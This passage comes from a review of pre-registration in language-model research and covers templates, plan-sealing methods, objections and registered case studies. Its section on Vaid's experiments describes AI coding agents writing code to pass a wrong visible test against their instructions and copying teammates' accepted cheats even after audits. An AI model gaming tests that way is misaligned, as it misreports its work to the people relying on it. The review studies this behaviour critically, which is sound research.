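Hofman and colleagues designed their pre-registration template for predictive modelling, where researchers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and measure its accuracy on a third, the test set. The template has two parts because training and tuning are meant to be exploratory, which makes a single plan written at the start a poor fit. Before training, researchers register the question, the outcome to predict, the data they will use, the measure of success and the baselines (simpler or older methods for comparison). After tuning but before testing, they register the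 finished model, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list what they changed since the first part.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression among American school-leavers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. The students could study the training data before registering a plan, but the researchers had shuffled the outcomes to prevent them from finding correlations.

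The students struggled most with committing to decisions. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, one predicting a category and the other a number. Others couldn't decide how to fill in missing answers, or left out details such as how to convert a five-point scale to yes or no. Several had to be reminded to register a decision rather than a list of things to try. One student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. The students completed the second part of the form faster because the model already existed and they only had to describe it.

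At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing. Three said they would respect the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, even though they had just spent over an hour using a form designed to prevent this. They might, for example, try other settings until accuracy improved, which would make the final score too high unless they reported every attempt. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

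Five of the six saw value in the template. But the participants were volunteers from one university, the researchers coached them as they worked, and there was no comparison group. The study is good evidence about which boxes people struggle to fill in, but it can't show whether registered models have more accurate test scores. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the researchers most likely to register may be those who were already careful.

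### When the questions and the model already exist

A registration is harder to trust when the researchers could already have run the experiment. If the team comparing A and B had bought access to both, it could have run the 400 questions on Monday, seen a 4-point lead, and registered a predicted lead of 3 points on Tuesday.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish between the dataset, the model's outputs and people's judgements of those outputs. They argue that registration is still worthwhile with a public dataset, as long as the outputs and scores don't exist yet. This is reasonable for a new system that takes weeks to build. But researchers can generate outputs from a public model in minutes, and nobody else can tell whether they did so before registering.

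In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026), the plans for two of the experiments are dated 14 May 2026, and both experiments ran and received their verdicts within about 15 minutes that evening. Nothing suggests that Lu tried them earlier, but experiments this short are easy to run before writing the plan.

Honest researchers have a milder version of the problem when they have read other people's results on the same benchmark, or used it for another project, and their "prediction" draws on what they remember. One of Hofman and colleagues' students raised this. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, distinguishes out-of-sample tests from prospective registration. An out-of-sample test doesn't use the outcomes to fit the theory, while prospective registration fixes the prediction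 before the outcomes exist. An out-of-sample test is still useful, but readers have to trust that the researchers didn't choose the prediction method after seeing how well it did.

The surest remedy is to pre-register before some necessary part of the study exists. Researchers can then collect a new test set, as Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest, or wait for a new model. Søgaard and colleagues write their paper as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic objects that requiring new test sets would rule out most NLP research, because few papers introduce new data. The supporter answers that a rule that made people write new test sets would not be a bad thing.

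### Registering for the next model

In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a form of pre-registration for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to label thousands of documents. The researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them with the planned analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses data from the first eligible model released after registration. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, so it might specify model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

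To test the idea, they played a researcher who wants a false result. In one task, the model read 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before the public had chatbots, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each. Presumably, AI had written none of them. In the other task, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. There was no diet or other intervention between the days, so the second day should have been lower about half the time.

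Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations. In one, they told the model to consider evidence that the review could be AI-generated, and in another, they described the second day as a follow-up on which healthier substitutions might appear. In others, they added worked examples, put ten items in one prompt, or changed only the settings that control randomness. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They tested the configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released.

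| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Failures in the registered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

They also followed their own advice and registered their study on 25 March 2026, when fourteen of the models were already out. The first eligible new model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model released before registration failed on Grok 4.20.

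An adversary could try to pick a configuration that will survive, but at least 60% of hacks still failed when the adversary chose the one with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 50% failed when the study was restricted to a single company's models, though the samples were small. The protocol also did not seem to suppress real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, an effect found on one model reappeared on the next about as often as when they measured the same model again. The protocol does require a wait, which would have averaged two weeks for a researcher registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

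### How much of this is chance?

The registered result, 6 out of 7, is weak evidence. Its 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 97%, and even that is too narrow because all seven comparisons involve the same two models. The earlier of the two, GPT-5.4, came out shortly before the registration and was not on its list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say that it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but it does affect the count, which would have been 5 out of 5 if they had started from GPT-5.3, the last model on the list. The conclusion would be the same, but a registration for the next model should also name the model to compare it with.

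The 53% bar for the diaries is a larger problem. A model that picked days by tossing a coin would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100. If the next model also tossed a coin, the "hack" would fail 69% of the time even if the protocol had no effect, compared with the observed 72.7%.

Thomas and colleagues publish the result for every model and configuration, which allows a better comparison. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 valid results reached 53%, the threshold for a "hack". Configurations that had reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time (12 of 44), compared with 24% (31 of 129) for those that hadn't. Hacking one model therefore barely predicted hacking the next, so most of the 44 hacks were probably luck.

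Two of the configurations used the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable word. They differed only in a setting that removes improbable words from consideration, so they should have behaved identically. But none of the five hacks with one configuration carried over, while five of the seven with the other did.

Thomas and colleagues also varied the bar and report that the share of hacks that fail stays high unless the bar is very low. A recalculation for the diaries from their published results confirms this, and the last column shows why.

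| Bar for a hack | Hacks found | Failed on the next model | Share of all results below the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 86 | 41% | 51% |
| 53% | 44 | 73% | 76% |
| 55% | 19 | 84% | 90% |
| 57% | 7 | 100% | 96% |

A higher threshold is harder for any result to reach, whether or not the configuration hacked the previous model. Only two results reach 59%, the threshold Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance, and neither carried over.

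The peer reviews give stronger evidence. In them, a hack carried over 26% of the time, while a configuration that had not been a hack became one only 10% of the time. Some configurations evidently misled more than one model, although most hacks did not carry over. With a threshold of 5% instead of 3%, nine hacks remained and none carried over.

The protocol is still useful because one registered attempt on a new model will usually expose a lucky result, just as a fresh sample would. Thomas and colleagues say that the protection comes from the commitment. They point out that four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and then searched would probably have found one that worked. The experiment does not settle how well the protocol works against a prompt that leads every model in the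 same direction. On the diaries, worked examples produced eight hacks, and five of them carried over.

The protocol also replaces only the model and keeps the same data. If a researcher chose the 100 diaries because they favoured the claim, an accurate new model would probably favour it too. The protocol can test whether language models in general show some bias, but testing model C does not help a team find out whether model A beats model B. That team would do better to register first and then have someone else write or sample the questions.

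### Ways to seal a plan

Whatever a team registers, readers need some assurance that the plan hasn't changed since. The usual methods prove different things.

| Method | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | An independent organisation held this text on this date | The plan can stay private for years |
| Hashed file | The file matches the one that produced the hash | Gives no date unless somebody else recorded the hash |
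| Public commit | The repository held this version, and later edits leave a trace | The date in the commit comes from the author's own computer |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | Readers can't see the plan until the author releases it |
| Local record | Nothing, to an outsider | The author can change both the file and its date |

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) wrote a hash of each plan into the plan's header. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character gives a completely different code. An automatic check rejected any change after which the plan and hash no longer matched. Corrections had to go into a new version, with the old one left in place. This prevents accidental or quiet edits, but an author who changes the plan can also replace the hash. The real safeguard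 is the repository's public history, which would show the replacement.

Version control software keeps a project's history by saving each set of changes as a "commit". Hofman and colleagues suggest committing both parts of their pre-registration form as a lightweight alternative to a registry, which takes almost no extra work for researchers who already keep their code this way. The commit is convincing only if the author uploads the plan to a public host before the data exist, because an author can set a commit's date to anything and rewrite a history that nobody else has copied. With a trusted timestamp, an independent service signs the plan's hash together with the time, so the author can prove the date later without having shown anyone the plan.

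Lu's study included a script that was supposed to automatically block publication if a plan was missing or too recent. In September 2026 Lu found that the script was not connected to anything, and could find no evidence that it ever had been. Lu concludes that the time-stamp provides a record but does not block publication, which is true of every method in the table.

None of the five methods can show that a plan was the only one, or that it was written before anyone ran the experiment. Even the strongest can show only that the plan existed by a certain date. A researcher could seal 20 predictions and publish the one that came true. Registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans. The Open Science Framework lets authors keep a plan private for up to four years and then makes it public, though AsPredicted lets them keep it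 private indefinitely, as van Miltenburg and colleagues note.

Two other proposals would have researchers list their attempts. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the number of prompts, which models they tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Lu keeps a catalogue from which no study may be deleted, and reports that 17 of its 18 concluded studies were negative. There is little apparent reason to invent negative results, so the catalogue is reassuring about Lu's work. Readers still can't verify that a catalogue is complete. Only someone who sees every run, such as the company hosting the model, could do that, and no outside party sees the runs of a downloaded model.

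### The objections

The most common complaint is that registration slows exploration. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, the sceptic cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that what the model learned in one language carried over best to languages of similar structure. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance everything that turned out to be interesting. The supporter replies that such work is exploratory and needn't be registered. Vaccaro adds that a registered follow-up can then confirm any surprises. These replies show that the rules leave room for exploration, but they don't remove the sceptic's worry that registration will become a badge of honour and that supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable hypotheses. The supporter says he would welcome that bias.

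Another complaint is that cheating is too easy, because a researcher can try many versions of an experiment and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro answers that a false statement about pilot runs is a lie on the record, which is riskier than omitting something nobody asked about. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say more bluntly that researchers have to trust one another at some point. Both replies are fair, but they imply that registration does more to restrain researchers who fool themselves than those who set out to fool others. Registration is still worthwhile, since most p-hacking seems to come from self-deception.

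John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, go further and doubt that pre-registration has any benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". They argue that registration works in other sciences because a second attempt is expensive. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion: researchers will make more attempts if each costs almost nothing, so they have more need of a commitment that restrains them. She compares this with reviews of published literature, which anyone can redo at their desk but which researchers now commonly register. She is right that restraint is needed, but Horton and colleagues are right that a time-stamp alone provides little of it, which is the reason to combine registration with a new model or new questions.

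Machine learning researchers customarily publish their code, which lets others repeat the final run but doesn't show them the 30 prompts that may have been tried before it. Reviewers with a deadline are unlikely to look for alternatives themselves. Some people nonetheless think publishing code is enough without pre-registration.

The strongest objection is that pre-registration suits explanation better than engineering. Psychologists usually ask whether an effect exists, while many machine learning researchers are trying to build something and change it daily until it works. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that even psychologists debate whether registration can apply to the development of computational methods. It suggests registering the procedure for choosing a model's settings instead of the settings themselves. This would help with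 a common unfairness that Hofman and colleagues describe, in which researchers tune their own method for weeks but barely tune the baseline. A registered plan could give both the same number of tuning runs.

Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic also argues that a registered failure proves very little. Engineers typically claim that a technique helps in at least one implementation. A single success can establish this, but refuting it would require trying every implementation. The claim has this form only because it is so vague. If researchers instead register the prediction that a specific version, with a set amount of tuning, will beat a given baseline by 3 points on named tasks, one study can refute that prediction. The wider claim survives, as it should, and readers learn where the technique fell short.

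Pre-registration also raises worries about priority. Van Miltenburg and colleagues hope that registered reports will let people work slowly without fear of being overtaken. The sceptic thinks that researchers would instead rush to register ideas, since a plan takes less work than a paper, and so discourage others from pursuing them. Keeping plans private until publication avoids this, but then two groups doing the same study get no warning of the overlap.

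Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only for confirmatory work where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as systems that support medical or legal decisions. They reason that errors in NLP research do little harm because others can quickly rerun an experiment and correct them. This is a sensible place to start, but it is harder to decide which work needs registration now that AI companies rely on evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, and outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model.

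### What happened in psychology

Vaccaro cites several studies as early evidence that registration works in psychology. In the best known, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in 2021. The first hypothesis in each was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is implausibly high, given how little statistical power most psychology experiments have had. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from registration, because researchers chose which format to use. They may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted, and many registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody suspected that the original was wrong. The format also changes several things at once. Reviewers can improve the design, the plan limits later choices,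 and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. That promise alone would lower the share of positive results, even without p-hacking, because more negative results would be published.

Ordinary pre-registration, which comes with no promise of publication, has a weaker record. In 2024, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and were more likely to include a power calculation, but they reported positive results about as often, and their effects were no smaller. This comparison isn't randomised either. Still, it suggests that the promise to publish may matter more than the time-stamp, which would favour the format that the NeurIPS workshops tried over the easier one that most later proposals recommend. Journals that adopted the workshops' format for language models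 would also have to require new questions or a new model, because authors could otherwise run the whole experiment before submitting the plan.

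## Registered experiments on language models and their outcomes

Researchers can register a prediction without a journal's promise to publish it, and OpenAI did so for GPT-4. As the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company wanted to know how well the model would write code before it had trained it. It measured how often smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, solved problems from HumanEval. It then extended the trend with a formula:

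−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

C is the computing power used in training, E is the average over problems, and α and k are constants that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. Every tenfold increase in C divides the left-hand side by the same factor.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the miss. But it hadn't said how large an error would count as a failure, and it hadn't published the predictions beforehand, so outsiders have to trust its account of when it made them and whether they succeeded.

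### SPECFORM's 108 checks

At the other extreme, Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, planned the SPECFORM trial down to the sentences the paper could contain. A psychological theory written in words leaves a programmer many choices, such as which variables matter, so two programmers can turn one theory into different programs. Panossian asked whether a stricter layout narrows those choices for language models. The prose layout gives each statement of a theory as an ordinary conditional sentence, while the "contract" layout puts the same words on three lines labelled HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. Panossian predicted that GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 would write programs that behave more alike when working from contracts.

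In each of the trial's 16 blocks, both models turned five theories into programs under both layouts, for 20 calls per block and 320 in all. A random bit decided which half of the block's materials got the contract layout. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 and took the 16 bits from a later broadcast of NIST's public random-number service, so nobody could know the assignment while writing the plan. If the layout makes no difference, swapping the two labels within a block only reverses the sign of that block's result. The p-value is therefore the share of all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments that favour contracts at least as much as the real one did.

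A fixed script changed the inputs of each program and recorded how its 11 outputs moved. One hypothesis concerned changes to a single input and the other concerned changes to two inputs at once. For each theory, the script measured the distance d between the two models' responses, and the main measure compares the layouts:

M = 2(d_prose − d_contract) / (d_prose + d_contract)

M had to be at least 0.15, meaning that contracts bring the two programs about 14% closer together. The other main measure, identifiability, is how often a program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for the other four theories. It had to reach 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

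These thresholds belonged to a list of 27 criteria. Each criterion had to hold for both hypotheses, and for each hypothesis it had to hold for both the raw sizes of the responses and their ranks. The prediction therefore had to pass 108 evaluations, and it passed 19.

| Change and scale | Criteria passed, of 27 | M | p-value for M | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, raw sizes | 4 | 0.031 | 0.40 | 52% |
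| One input, ranks | 3 | −0.038 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Two inputs, raw sizes | 6 | 0.517 | 0.001 | 47% |
| Two inputs, ranks | 6 | 0.069 | 0.028 | 50% |

The registered verdict was "not supported" for both hypotheses. With two inputs and raw sizes, however, contracts brought the programs about 41% closer together, a result that remained significant after correction for the study's 20 tests. With ranks, the same programs were only 7% closer, which is below the threshold of 0.15. Panossian noticed afterwards that ranking compresses differences, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The data are not enough to determine whether the effect is small or the ranks understate it.

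### Does so strict a rule inform or hide?

A rule that demands 108 passes could easily reject a true theory, because a test that requires every criterion to pass has little statistical power. In this case, though, a rule that required only the two main measures would have given the same result, since identifiability stayed at chance in every row. The rule also stopped Panossian from presenting the best of 20 p-values as a discovery. The plan said in advance that no secondary result could count as a partial success, and Panossian kept to this.

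The rule allowed only two verdicts for a valid run, "supported" or "not supported", so it did not distinguish a refuted prediction from an uncertain one. In the top row of the table, M is 0.031 with a p-value of 0.40, which implies a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. That interval includes both zero and the 0.15 threshold, so the A-against-B team would call the result inconclusive. If the true M were exactly 0.15, this test would have been significant only about a third of the time. The interval in the second row, roughly −0.11 to 0.04, does rule out 0.15.

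Panossian also concedes that the plan contained no positive control, such as a pair of programs with a known difference for the script to detect. The plan badly needed one because most of the programs hardly reacted to anything. Depending on the output, 68% to 96% of recorded responses were exactly zero.

Under the plan, any failed integrity check would make a run invalid, so that the author couldn't decide later which problems were serious. During the two-input stage, three runs timed out while checking stored time-stamp files. Panossian repeated them, which broke a rule against second attempts, and the software recorded the stage as invalid. Panossian made an exception and treats the stage as valid, because the timeouts came before the script had read any experimental data and the final files matched their records. This is reasonable, but the plan was meant to rule out this kind of judgement.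 Panossian now recommends registering a retry policy. The joint verdict doesn't depend on this, since the single-input hypothesis had already failed.

### Hypothesis or instrument?

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) spent most of the project on a question that SPECFORM left open, whether a failed test reflects a problem with the hypothesis or with the instrument. The hypothesis was that a model choosing between two routes holds information about the route it rejects. Gemma-4-31B read small route puzzles and answered A or B. A probe then used the model's internal activity just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second stop on the rejected route. The probe got credit for a puzzle only if it was right on both versions, which would happen by guessing about 2.8% of the time.

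The registered test required the probe to beat four simpler methods, with the 95% interval for each margin above zero. The strongest of these methods used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without access to the model's internal activity. On development data, the probe had scored 3.0% and this method 15.6%, so the probe was likely to fail. Sion ran the test anyway, without changing the probe. On 293 new pairs of puzzles, the probe scored 2.0% and the strongest method 19.5%. The probe beat only one of the four methods.

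Sion then treated the test set as used up. All the follow-up work used development data, and the paper labels it exploratory. This work soon showed that the probe was faulty, because it couldn't identify even the first stop on the chosen route, which the puzzle states outright. The probe had represented each candidate stop by its name, without context. When Sion instead used the model's internal activity at the point where it read the name, a new probe correctly identified the rejected stop in up to 69% of pairs.

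This apparent new support for the hypothesis had another possible explanation. Each puzzle had only two stops at that depth, so the new probe might have been identifying the chosen stop and then picking the other one. A method that did this scored 82%. Sion had already written a plan for another confirmatory test but shelved it before generating any data, because a high score would have been consistent with both explanations.

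A third design gave the rejected route two possible continuations and swapped them between matched puzzles, so that elimination no longer helped. One positive control required the probe to identify the first stop on the chosen route 80% of the time. In the first attempt it did so 40% of the time, and Sion called the main result inconclusive. With more training data, the probe reached 89% on this control. It picked the right continuation 76% of the time for the chosen route and 52% of the time for the rejected route (interval 48% to 56%), where chance was 50%.

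That is fair evidence that this probe finds little or nothing under these conditions. It doesn't show that the information is absent, and the probe reached 70% on the rejected route when the puzzle's rules came in a different order. Sion decided against a final registered test because a test with 600 groups of puzzles would have had only about 35% power to detect a 2-point advantage. That was better than running a weak test and reporting "no effect". But by the usual formula about 1,900 groups would have given 80% power, and the whole project had cost about $4 in cloud computing, so a larger test seems to have been affordable.

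### A prediction that came out backwards

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) registered expected success rates for a method of steering models. The method adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity to make it perform a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb. Nadaf tested the method on 12 tasks and six models, and many of the forecasts were far too low.

| Task | Registered range | Measured range |
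|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35% to 55% | 82% to 98% |
| Plural | 30% to 50% | 85% to 100% |
| Capitalising a word | 0% to 5% | 3% to 87% |
| Naming the first letter | 5% to 20% | 36% to 78% |
| Reversing a word | 0% to 8% | 3% to 39% |

Nadaf expected steering to fail on the last three tasks and included them for that reason. Nadaf counts two of these predictions as falsified and reports that reversing a word behaved as predicted, though the 39% result is well outside the registered range. Readers can see this discrepancy because the ranges were registered as numbers.

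The study's main hypothesis is harder to score because Nadaf states it in two contradictory ways. The hypothesis concerns whether researchers can read the right answer from a model's intermediate activity when steering works and when it fails. Nadaf writes in the abstract that the answer was expected to be unreadable wherever steering fails, but in the introduction that some answers were expected to be readable even where it fails. Answers were readable despite failed steering in 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model, so the results nearly matched the first version and fit the second poorly.

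Nadaf says plainly that the hypothesis was wrong and stresses the opposite pattern, in which steering worked although the decoder could not read the answer. This happened in 10 combinations, but a more flexible decoder later read the answer in five of them, so half of the unexpected results were due to the limits of the first decoder. Before running the experiments, Nadaf could have registered a table of the four possible outcomes (steering works or fails, and the answer is readable or not) and marked which ones would count against the hypothesis.

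### Failed but not falsified

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each word and stores intermediate results from every pass. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much damage compressing these stored results causes. Its 21 registrations contain 176 criteria in total. Sixty criteria failed, but Lu and colleagues count only five of those as falsified.

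The two numbers differ because many predictions came with a separate falsification condition. In one case, the researchers predicted that a standard estimate of the damage would be too low by a factor of at least 1.5 for one kind of rounding relative to another. They would give up the underlying theory if the factor was below 1.2. A factor between 1.2 and 1.5 would fail the prediction without falsifying the theory. The measured factor was 1.13, which falsified the theory. Another theory implied that a few extreme sequences would push a certain ratio at least 0.5 away from 1. The ratio moved by 0.21, and the verdict was "fail (not falsified)".

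This is a useful middle category, much like "inconclusive" in the A-against-B study, and SPECFORM would have been easier to read with one. But Lu and colleagues weakened it by comparing the thresholds with the measured value and ignoring its uncertainty. When they repeated the rounding measurement on text that the model had written itself, the factor was 1.21, which would not have met the falsification condition. The low count of falsified claims also depends on where they set the thresholds, since a generous condition can leave a theory unfalsified even when its prediction is far off.

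Lu and colleagues predicted that three layers would account for at least half of an effect. This criterion failed because the layers' contributions don't add up to a whole, so a layer's "share" wasn't meaningful, and the measured values ranged from 4% to 256%. They kept the failure on record, registered a better measure and applied it to 12 new sequences. The top three layers had a median share of 76% on the new measure, and all three new criteria passed.

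A replication on new data can repeat a flaw in the original study. On 1,119 school mathematics problems, one compression scheme scored 3.3 points below a simpler one. Lu and colleagues had not predicted this gap, so they registered it as a prediction and tested it on 1,119 other problems, where the gap was 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.6. When they re-marked the saved answers with a lenient rule that accepts the last number in the text, the two gaps shrank to 0.2 and 0.0 points. The replication had used the same strict marking rule as the original, so it could rule out a lucky sample but not a difference in how the models laid out their answers.

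### Forecasts that broke

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies the sudden appearance of abilities during training. Howe keeps a "kill ledger", a list of failed predictions and of registered conditions for giving up a claim. Four of those conditions were met. Howe trained small models that learn to copy repeated sequences, but only after they develop a component that attends to the preceding word. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, copying appeared a median of 975 training steps after this component passed a set strength.

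Howe turned that into a fixed rule that copying should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the component passes the threshold. The rule was right for all 10 new models with a wider design and for 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. It also gave no false alarms on models that could never learn to copy, either because they had a single layer or because their training data contained no repetition.

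Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using a language in which attending to the preceding word is useful in itself. The alarm went off falsely in all 10 models that couldn't learn to copy. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in this language. The paper calls the stricter alarm a repair, but Howe had registered it before running the experiment, so it was a prediction that the experiment tested.

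The fixed delay did not hold either. Halving the size of each training adjustment, or the number of examples per step, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the appearance of copying. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. To test this after-the-fact pattern, Howe registered an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tried it at a new training setting. Copying appeared within that interval in all five models.

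The procedure was sound, but the test was weak, because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The interval is also as wide as the full range in the earlier 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to 7,480, more than four times the original width of 300 steps. The new rule applies more widely but gives a less precise prediction for any one model.

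Howe abandoned one signal from earlier experiments on a different kind of sudden learning. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in its registered confirmation it mostly detected Howe's own interventions in the training. A registered comparison was also badly chosen. It ranked forecasting methods by how well they ordered the models by when the change occurred, and a method based on ordinary training loss tied for first. But that method gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe reported the tie as a failed prediction and now gives the warning time alongside the ranking.

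### Cheating among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 registered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. Vaid predicted that agents would copy a teammate's cheat because the shared record marked it as accepted.

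The effect appeared, with 94% of agents cheating after they saw an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. As predicted, copying fell when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

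Vaid's second explanation for the remaining copying is that other agents learn a working method from a cheat in the record. Comparing labels can show that permission matters, but a theory that permission is the main cause should also predict how much copying will remain without it. Vaid registered a prediction interval for each hypothesis, but the protocols won't be public until the article is published, so readers can't yet compare the intervals with the results.

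Unexpectedly, a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. A registered follow-up experiment traced the difference to a single sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

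Vaid's comparison of random and clustered networks was also inconclusive. Vaid planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, and cheating reached 34% of agents where the links were random and 26% where they formed clusters. The experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Because cheating spreads within a network, agents in the same network are not independent, so the comparison rests on those 12. Vaid says the design had little power to detect the difference. The network results also complicate the claim that cheating carries over to new tasks. In a two-problem conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others, but in the networks none of 3,055 agents did.

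Vaid planned the pooled analysis after the experiments and treats only the original tests as confirmatory. That caution is justified because the two pooling methods give different odds ratios for seeing an accepted cheat, 119 and 63. One method also drops any model that never cheated in either condition, which would exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from its result.

### What the researchers did next

All of these researchers published their failures. They differ in how far they tested the explanations.

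| Study | What went wrong | Explanation or repair | Registered test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panossian | 89 of 108 evaluations failed | Two readings of the one result that moved | None |
| Sion | Probe lost to a method that used only the text and the model's choice | Faulty probe; new probe and new puzzles | None for the hypothesis |
| Nadaf | Models did tasks they were expected to fail | Large models may handle letters by matching patterns | None |
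| Lu and colleagues | A measure made no sense | New measure | Passed on 12 sequences |
| Howe | Fixed delay broke when training changed | Delay proportional to alarm time | Right for 5 of 5 models |
| Vaid | Agents cheated before seeing a cheat | One sentence in the instructions | 30 of 68 against 4 of 68 |

The explanations in the top three rows may be correct, but each author had already seen the results being explained. Vaid's explanation is the best supported because the follow-up changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the task the same.

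### When a repair needs a new registration

A dated note is enough for a correction that the results could not have influenced. In the third design, Sion first assumed that a guesser would get both puzzles in a pair right 25% of the time. But a guesser who always gives opposite answers will get both right half of the time, and in simulations of such guessers the planned test produced a false discovery every time. Sion corrected the test before recording any data for it, so the amended plan was as good as a new one. Repeating a calculation after a timeout is also harmless if it can only give the same answer.

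Researchers need to register a repair anew when they choose it after seeing the results and it changes what would count as success. Such repairs include a new measure, threshold or scoring method, and a narrower claim. Howe's proportional delay and Lu and colleagues' new measure were both repairs of this kind, and both got a fresh test.

Suppose the team comparing A and B finds that its scoring script crashes on some answers from both models. If nobody has computed the lead, the team can fix the script and record the change. Now suppose the team sees a lead of 1 point and then decides that the script is unfair to A's layout. It should still publish the lenient scores next to the strict ones, since they may well be more accurate. But the registered verdict doesn't change, and a claim that A leads by 3 points under lenient scoring needs a new plan and new questions. The new test must also vary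 whatever the larger lead might depend on. If the marking rule is suspect, the team must mark some answers by hand as well as use new questions, as the gap that vanished in Lu and colleagues' work shows.

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

These studies can't be used to estimate how often registered predictions about language models fail. The rate depends on what counts as one prediction. For Lu and colleagues, 34% of criteria failed and 3% were falsified. In SPECFORM, 82% of the 108 evaluations failed, as did both of its hypotheses, and all the evaluations come from the same 320 programs.

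Researchers also choose how hard their predictions are to meet, from an interval as wide as Howe's last one, which will seldom miss, to a rule as strict as Panossian's, which will seldom pass. A field that registered easier predictions could halve its failure rate and learn less from its experiments.

Selective publication biases these results in an unknown direction. Researchers may drop studies that fail, but those who preregister a plan may be unusually willing to publish a failure, and a paper about a failed prediction is easier to notice when the failure is interesting. Psychology's figure of 44% support came from registered reports, which largely avoid this problem.

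For language models, someone would have to start from the plans instead of the papers. They could take every relevant plan on a public registry in a given year, pick one primary prediction from each, and follow each prediction to an outcome, including those from abandoned plans. That count would still miss the plans Howe and Vaid kept in their own repositories.

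## Randomised trials with people

To find out whether a model helps people do their work, researchers have to measure people's performance. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign who works with AI, or which tasks allow it. Any differences between the groups at the start are then due to chance, which a confidence interval accounts for.

### Experienced programmers and early-2025 tools

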